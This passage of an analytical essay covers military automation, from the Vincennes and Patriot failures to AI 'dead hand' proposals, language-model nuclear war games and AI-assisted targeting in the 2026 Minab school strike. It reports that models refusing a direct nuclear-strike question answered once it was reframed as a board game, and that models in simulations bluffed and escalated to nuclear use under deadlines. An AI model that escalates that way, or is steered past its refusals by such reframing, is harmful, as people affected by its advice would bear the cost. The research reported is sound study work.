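| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, with a transponder code of a type that any aircraft can send | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
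| 06:52 | 25 miles away at 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending |
| 06:53 | 15 miles away at 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 06:54 | 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, climbing, at 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. Fogarty's team had a good explanation for the fighter code. A transponder is a radio that replies to coded signals from a ship or a control tower. The operator who identified aircraft had aimed his equipment at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off. He had to move the area it covered by hand, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground instead of the airliner.

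The investigators never fully explained the altitude reports. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent may have read out the range, which was falling, and others may have heard it as the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit. One figure the crew remembered, 7,800 feet at six miles, matched the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

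The wrong speed may have come from another aircraft. Ships in the Gulf shared their radar tracks over a data link, and the Vincennes had briefly numbered the airliner 4474 before adopting another ship's number for it. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly jet about 110 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds while the jet was flying at 448 knots. This could be a coincidence. The investigators found that no other aircraft ever had the airliner's new number, but anyone who entered the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data.

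### Why the correct data did not help

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, followed the battle on large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed. They could not show its altitude, which appeared only on a small read-out on a console. One of the screens showed the airway to Dubai as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was inside the airway but three or four miles from its centre, and Rogers found this suspicious.

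Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the usual air-defence post. The trusted officer's console showed the correct altitude, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The inexperienced officer had trouble with the weapons controls, and another operator pressed a button more than 20 times before the system accepted the request for missile guidance.

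The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots with a jammed gun. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 12 miles away, and he sent repeated warnings that nobody answered. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes.

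The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the airliner at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat. His decision was easier, since the airliner was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight. But his judgement shows that the information available in the Gulf that morning was good enough for someone to assess the airliner correctly.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. The crew believed one another over the machine, so automation bias cannot explain this mistake. The computer calculated the altitude correctly, but the display hid it from the captain. The crew also expected an attacker, and nobody in the chain of command was clearly responsible for checking.

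This is still a poor argument for letting Aegis fire by itself. Local orders required crews to label every unidentified aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. A program that fired at any such aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

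Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After reading Fogarty's findings, he still thought the false reports of a descent were unlikely to have determined the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report might have been "pivotal". Crist's view is more convincing, because Crowe himself recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a change that would have little value if captains did not use the information.

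### How a tenth of a second became 687 metres

Patriot's best-known failure came from an arithmetic error. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the strike also wounded 97 people and that the battery defending the area did not fire.

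Engineers had designed Patriot for Europe, where it was supposed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying more than twice as fast as those aircraft. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, explains what went wrong. After Patriot's radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed echoes only from the range gate, a small area around that point. The computer kept tracking the Scud if it appeared there and ignored it otherwise.

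Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., which repeats forever, as one third (0.333...) does in decimal. The computer's registers, which held numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so it had to cut the fraction short. This made each tenth of a second about 95 billionths of a second too small. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the total error was 0.34 seconds. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres a second travels 687 metres in that time.

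| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A slow clock can measure a short interval quite accurately, because the start and end times have nearly the same error. The full shift therefore implies that the computer was comparing times it had not converted in the same way.

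After about 20 hours of continuous running, Patriot's range gate had shifted by half its width, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that nobody was running the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

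The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War. David Parnas had said programmers would have no chance to make such changes during a nuclear attack. Even in the Gulf War, the corrections came too late to save the soldiers at Dhahran. Officials had wrongly assumed that crews would use the system as its designers intended, when they could have asked the crews how long they had been running it.

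### From 96 percent to 59 percent

Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have stopped the Scud, and nobody knows how likely it was to succeed. Patriot fired at about 44 of the roughly 80 Scuds that came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Army reported an overall success rate of 96 percent in March 1991, then lowered it to 69 percent in May and to 59 percent in April 1992. These figures come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that began with a panel of the American Physical Society.

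Out of 44 engagements, 96 percent means about 42 successes and 59 percent means about 26. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, published in September 1992, found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud in about 9 percent of engagements, or four. In another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. That April, GAO had told Congress that the Patriot project manager's two main documents did not support his claim of about 70 percent success.

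The Army had little evidence, partly by choice. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and so discovered the clock error. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer examined about a third of the impact sites days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. Sullivan and colleagues explain that the Army then counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of success, although the searches had been too incomplete to support this.

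The crews' screens could also mislead them. The system would record a kill even if a Patriot missile exploded at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to do any damage. The Iraqis had lengthened their Scuds to increase the range, and the longer missiles tended to break up on their own as they fell. On television, a Scud breaking up near a Patriot explosion looked like a hit. The counts of destroyed trucks in Vietnam had suffered from the same problem.

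Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two researchers at MIT, used the television footage to test the Army's figures. Their critics objected that news cameras were too slow. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot has to explode within 5 to 10 metres of it. The footage could therefore show a large miss but not confirm a hit. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the explosion appeared at least about 200 metres from the Scud, roughly the distance it moves in three frames. Even after subtracting 70 metres for uncertainty about exactly when the Patriot exploded, the miss distance was more than 130 metres.

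They scored 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements, and their results contradicted the Army's. Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections to the video method and found most of them weak. They thought the Army should have used the tapes, though they did not produce a success rate of their own. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

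The 96 percent claim was overconfident even in March 1991, because the Army knew it had recorded almost nothing and the Israelis already doubted its results. The 59 percent figure is possible but poorly supported, and a much lower one seems more likely, though the Army's defenders can fairly say that a shortage of proof does not show that Patriot missed.

### Shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003

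Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third mistake, in which a battery tracked an American fighter and the pilot bombed a radar in response.

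Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar detects and shows the result as an icon on the operators' screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In automatic mode, the system then fires unless the crew stops it, while in semi-automatic mode someone has to approve the launch. The two modes can differ little in practice, because a person with only the icon and a few seconds to judge it will usually accept the computer's classification. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

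The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot a "substantial success" overall. It also found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. According to SpaceNews, the board thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and commanders could not combine data from Patriot's radar with that from other sensors.

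Even a very accurate classifier would have caused trouble over Iraq, where there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Patriot's radars track 20,000 friendly flights and nine missiles. If the computer mistakes only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it will still report two aircraft as missiles. In Europe, where the designers had expected large Soviet attacks, the same error rate might have been acceptable.

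The Army Research Laboratory had also studied the shootdowns. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, its team blamed "undisciplined automation" for leaving crews with a poor picture of what was happening, and questioned whether the crews had enough expertise. Two of the laboratory's reports dealt with these problems in general. One of them, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), described how automation had turned air-defence crews from operators into supervisors. Supervising can be harder, because a supervisor may watch the system make correct decisions for weeks and then have a few seconds to notice a wrong one, with little practice at making such decisions himself.

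Giving operators more control would therefore help only if they were well trained, and the Army was slow to train them well. In its report for fiscal 2015, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons, found that Patriot training "remained inadequate" for complex engagements.

### When there is no time to decide

Some attacks are too fast for a person to handle without a computer. The Patriot missile of 1991 had a range of about 60 kilometres, which a Scud travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers in 30 seconds. In that time the defenders have to calculate where the Scud is going, launch an interceptor and guide it to within a few metres of the target. An operator has time to press a button, but not to do the calculations and guidance by hand. The crew at Dhahran would have been no better off without the computer, because nobody could have aimed the missiles manually.

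Warning times can be even shorter at sea. Crowe wrote that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles were probably the most serious threat in the Gulf and that their flight time was "a matter of seconds". The Navy sent an Aegis cruiser there mainly because of this threat.

Waiting can also be fatal. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for some time, but the ship fired nothing in its own defence. Its rapid-firing gun could detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but nobody had set it to do so.

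After the attack on the Stark, the Navy reminded its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons Rogers fired at the airliner fourteen months later. A rule that made it easier to fire would have protected the Stark, but it also made a mistake like the one on the Vincennes more likely. The two death tolls are not enough to determine which rule is better, because nobody knows how many attacks the new one deterred.

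The case for automatic fire is strongest against ballistic missiles, because they leave almost no time and no aircraft flies like one. Rogers had less than four minutes, but someone on his ship could have read the altitude in a few seconds. It therefore seems sensible to let the computer fire at missiles and to require a person to decide about aircraft. In 2003, however, the computer also classified each object as a missile or an aircraft. Engineers could reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only at objects that are clearly too fast and too steep to be aircraft. Missiles that home in on radars would remain a problem, because they can look much more like a fighter, and a crew that takes too long to check one may lose its radar.

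## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command since 2019

The case for letting Patriot fire automatically is that a person has little time to decide. In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence made a similar argument about the country's whole nuclear arsenal. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

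The title refers to Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, but the American version would have more authority. Perimeter reportedly waits for nuclear explosions, while the American computer would assess an incoming attack by itself and choose a response from a list the president had approved.

### Six minutes to decide

Lowther and McGiffin called the problem "attack-time compression", meaning that new weapons would leave even less time to respond than ballistic missiles do. A RAND engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can avoid radar altogether. If such weapons destroyed the command system first, the president might be unable to order retaliation, and an enemy who knew this might risk a surprise attack.

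Lowther and McGiffin wanted the president to choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. A computer would detect an attack, match it to one of those choices and send the order.

They listed three other options. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. Or it could place missiles near its enemies' borders, so that those countries had equally little time and might agree to negotiate.

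The article was more cautious than its title. It called AI "no panacea" and noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, which nobody can do with nuclear war. It also said that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". Still, Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, thought the article clearly favoured the AI option, which is a fair reading.

Automation can save the minutes that people spend on conference calls and decisions, but it can't make a missile appear on radar sooner. If a missile takes six minutes to arrive, a computer that needs both infrared and radar confirmation may spend most of that time waiting for radar. A computer that fires without waiting gives up dual phenomenology, as Garwin's 1979 plan did.

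### Had warning times really shrunk?

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disagreed. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) went through Russia's new weapons one by one. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a coastal city but could not reach the bomber base at Offutt, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they had done so for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had designed its new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said.

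He was right that Lowther and McGiffin had exaggerated the change, but the glider's longer flight does not necessarily give the president more time to respond. The glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar detects it later. The president may have more time in total but less after radar confirmation. In his answer about cruise missiles, he also conceded that Washington is vulnerable. He proposed simpler remedies, including mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters with instructions for submarine captains if the government is destroyed.

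Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country able to retaliate after any attack can tolerate a shorter warning. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. That is true, but retaliating faster would not stop missiles already in flight, so it would save American cities only by deterring the attack.

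*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. AI might reduce that confidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an attacker could use it to find previously hidden weapons. If both are right, the states most tempted to automate would be those with small or exposed arsenals, rather than the United States with its submarines.

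Peter Singer of the think tank New America had a different worry. He told Motherboard that the suggestion to strike first on the basis of intelligence warnings stood out to him. This option doesn't require AI, but it requires a reliable way to tell that an enemy is about to attack, which the KGB had wanted from RYAN.

### "If you're not first, you're last"

In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had misrepresented the earlier article. He wrote that AI was only one of four options, and that critics expected it to be perfect although people make mistakes too. He argued that nuclear safety had always depended on several layers of protection and that AI would need them as well. He expected AI to advance as rapidly as the Apollo programme had, and quoted a line from a comedy film about the need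 to be first.

Lowther's expectation of rapid progress has held up well. But Horowitz's main technical objection was the lack of real data, and that had not changed by 2026. Nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed country with nuclear missiles, so a program that learns to recognise such an attack still has to learn from simulations.

Lowther and McGiffin replied to this indirectly about five years later, when they restated the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They wrote that existing sensors collect plenty of data for training. Both sides are partly right. Countries test missiles often, so engineers have many real recordings of single launches, but none of a mass attack or of the jamming and decoys that might come with one.

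The restatement added that, after an election, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the computer would process warning data quickly and, during an attack, show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to an option and authorise the response itself. A president in a crisis could switch to automatic and tell the enemy so.

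The planning sessions are a good idea, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and may face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it. But a president could also practise with the present system.

Automatic mode is much harder to defend because the computer decides whether a warning is real, and it would do so in a crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their design avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president has already chosen the response, but the president cannot decide in advance whether a particular warning is real.

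Lowther and McGiffin's main protection against mistakes is to have several algorithms of different designs check the data. Unless all agree, a person has to step in. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one in 100 strange signals for a missile. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about one signal in a million. But if they all read the same infrared data, sunlight on a cloud may cause all three to make the same mistake, and the chance could stay close to one in 100. Lowther and McGiffin also wanted to keep dual phenomenology, which would help.

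### What AI does in nuclear command now

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research. They identified eight ways to use AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance to launching weapons, and agreed that the risks varied greatly. The table covers the functions closest to warning and command. Its last column draws on *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) and a June 2026 War on the Rocks interview with Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI.

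| Function | What AI could do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Distinguish missiles from other objects and notice faulty sensors | In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks |
| Attack assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to develop this |
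| Planning | Draft and check war plans, and revise them during a conflict | The Pentagon uses AI in planning conventional operations |
| Communications | Route messages automatically and change their path when needed | Little public evidence of use |
| Cyber defence | Find weaknesses in command networks | Work is under way |

Scharre and Depp judged that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was more interested in using AI for intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. These uses are quite different from the automated system Lowther and McGiffin had imagined, although secret projects may exist.

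Northrop Grumman's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. According to Agahi, a program could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such tools might have helped with some of the Cold War's false alarms. But tools that checked only the sensors would not have caught the chip failure in 1980, because the sensors were working.

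Attack assessment is riskier than sensor analysis because a program may identify a launch correctly but be unable to tell whether it is a test or an attack, which depends partly on politics. The specialists at the roundtable also worried that tools would gradually take on more important jobs. Software that removes false radar tracks could start to rank the remaining tracks by apparent threat, and officers might then treat the ranking as an assessment. The Federation of American Scientists recommended new tests and a new policy decision before any tool moves into a more sensitive role.

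One panellist argued that delay can be useful, because talking to another government through diplomats slows a crisis down. Hays makes a similar point about the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which designers intended to make arming them slower. He also thinks clearer warning data could give officials more time to confer. Whether faster analysis makes a mistaken launch less likely therefore depends on whether governments use the minutes it saves to check the warning or to fire earlier.

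### Are automated threats more believable?

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win because the other driver knows he can no longer swerve. An automated launch system might work in a similar way, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

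*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. All participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to help Estonia in certain ways. The warning, assigned at random, was a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. Participants then judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and whether to give in.

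Explicit threats were more believable and more effective than vague ones. Schwartz and Horowitz also found some evidence in all three samples that automation made an explicit threat more believable, more effective or both, but they called this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accident, but the politicians did not. Compared with a vague threat, an automated threat also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, so it could backfire on the country that made it.

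Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, the differences probably come from the warnings themselves. But the participants had no reason to doubt that the system was automatic. A real government would have to prove to its enemy that the system was on and that nobody would turn it off at the last moment. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president could presumably switch back to manual control, which makes the system safer but the threat less credible.

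Horowitz had opposed the dead hand in 2019, and he and Schwartz stressed that their results were not a reason to build one. But the results suggest why a government might want one. They also weaken the argument that automation would be used only to deter attacks, because in the experiment Russia used the threat to protect an invasion.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

Language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, have made it possible to run nuclear war games without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

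On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, without numbers to show which was more extreme. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to the side responsible.

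The models bluffed and reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs. They rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating. Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

| Model | Games won against other models | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
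|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | | |

The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to nuclear command, because advocates of automation want to use it when time is short. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. But the percentages imply small samples, with Claude's perfect record coming from six games and GPT-5.2's winless record from four. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

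*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes a simpler game played by nine models. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium", and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 9 means publicly arming the weapons and 10 means launching them and winning. The researchers kept the earlier rounds the same and changed only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the tenth round came from that change.

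Launching is always the winning move in this game, because Beta cannot retaliate. A model that launches may be playing well, so a high launch rate would not show that it would recommend a real attack. A difference in launch rates between languages is more worrying, because good advice about the same situation should not depend on the language.

Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the question as a board game. The game is therefore a poor guide to how a model would answer an officer who asked plainly. The result also shows that refusals are a weak safeguard, since rewording the question was enough to get around them.

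People launch nuclear weapons in war games too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games in which military officers, officials and academics could attack their opponent's nuclear command system through a weakness in its computers. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A launch by a language model therefore means little without human players to compare it with. Payne, whose own games had no human players, cites a 2024 comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

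War games can show that a model's advice changes with the deadline, language or wording, which is a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis. The games cannot establish how likely a model in real use would be to recommend a nuclear strike. In Payne's games every contest had a winner and nobody died, and a model playing a ruthless leader may only be playing the part. The games also leave out the officers who would receive the advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but it does not include human decision-makers either.

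### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes it as encouraging but not binding. The agreement is some evidence against Lowther and McGiffin's claim that moral concerns do not restrain China, though China might also have agreed out of self-interest.

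The US Congress adopted a similar principle in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be hard to reconcile with this principle. However, the provision is a statement of policy, and it allows AI in warning and planning.

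General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, went further in March 2025. He told senators that AI would speed up human decisions, but that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning data that reach the president.

It is less clear how officers should apply these promises. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. A senior official replied only that the administration supported human control.

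Russia did not take part in the 2024 statement, and its position is uncertain. The part officers still play in Perimeter is also uncertain. War on the Rocks mentions unconfirmed media reports that Perimeter now uses AI.

Even a clear promise would be difficult to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how a computer in a bunker works, and engineers could change its software overnight. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Governments could tell each other exactly which steps a person must take before a launch. That would not prove that they were telling the truth, but it would make clear what counts as breaking the promise.

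### What if the human always agrees?

A person who must approve a launch has little control if he always accepts the computer's assessment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) made this argument with a fictional story, *Artificial Escalation*, in which people take part in every decision but defer to the machine.

Field describes better evidence, from a study of airline automation. Pilots said they would not trust a computer's warning of an engine fire unless something else confirmed it. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards remembered confirmation that had never existed. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future" might also fail to use his own judgement.

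In 1980 American officers caught the false alerts partly by comparing NORAD's figures with data that came straight from the sensors. If an AI program combined all the data into one assessment, officers would still be involved in the decision, but they might have no separate data to check the assessment against and could only accept it or guess whether it was right.

The best reply to this concern is that a good program would produce fewer false alerts, but that benefit can be lost if officers become less alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises ten false alerts a year and officers miss one in 1,000, so one gets past them every 100 years on average. AI then reduces the false alerts to one a year. If the officers stay equally alert, one gets past them every 1,000 years. But if they come to trust the program and miss one in 20, one gets past them every 20 years, five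 times as often as without AI. To do as well as before, they must miss no more than one in 100.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and testing the software alone would not reveal them, so the roundtable's participants wanted to test people and AI together. Commanders could insert false alerts into realistic exercises and count how many the officers caught with and without the program, provided they kept the exercise data out of the live warning system. The results still might not hold in a crisis.

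## AI targeting and decision aids in conventional war

AI plays only a small part in nuclear command, as far as outsiders can tell, but armies already use it to choose conventional targets. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and one of the places they hit that day was a primary school. American staff had prepared much of the target list with Maven, a decision-support system that uses AI.

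### How Maven produces a target

Palantir, a software company, makes the Maven Smart System, named after an earlier Pentagon AI programme. The system gathers satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence in one place. Its computer vision software, which has learned to recognise objects in images, marks possible targets. Maven combines these with what the military already knows about each place and helps planners rank the proposed targets by priority. Senior American officials said they relied on it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

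An error can enter at any step.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors and analysts record what is at a location | The image is old, or an analyst's note goes into a system nobody checks |
| Identification | Software labels objects in the images | Camouflage or bad weather hides an object or makes it look like something else |
| Matching | The system adds what databases hold about the place | The database lists what the building used to be |
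| Ranking | The system orders the targets and suggests weapons | A wrong entry looks important and moves up the list |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects the target | The person has too little time, or nothing else to check the entry against |

Public figures on how well Maven recognises objects are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may be much better now. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish overlooking a missile launcher from labelling a bus as one, which is the error that puts a bus on the target list.

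The main attraction of AI targeting aids is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A staff that small has far fewer people who might notice something odd. Like the analysts who ran Igloo White in Vietnam, they may depend on the system for most of what they know about a target.

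### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

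The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more study. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In mid-October The Straits Times reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, planned to hold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

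Most of what outsiders know about the findings therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Their accounts agree that the central mistake was an outdated entry in the military's main intelligence database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and its play area to 2017 at the latest. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database.

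NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, so either the images were older than reported or nobody recognised what was in them.

The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians before a strike. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

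### Did AI cause the strike?

The first detailed account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that people had made the mistake and that early speculation about AI was wrong. Its sources were former military officials and others familiar with the operation.

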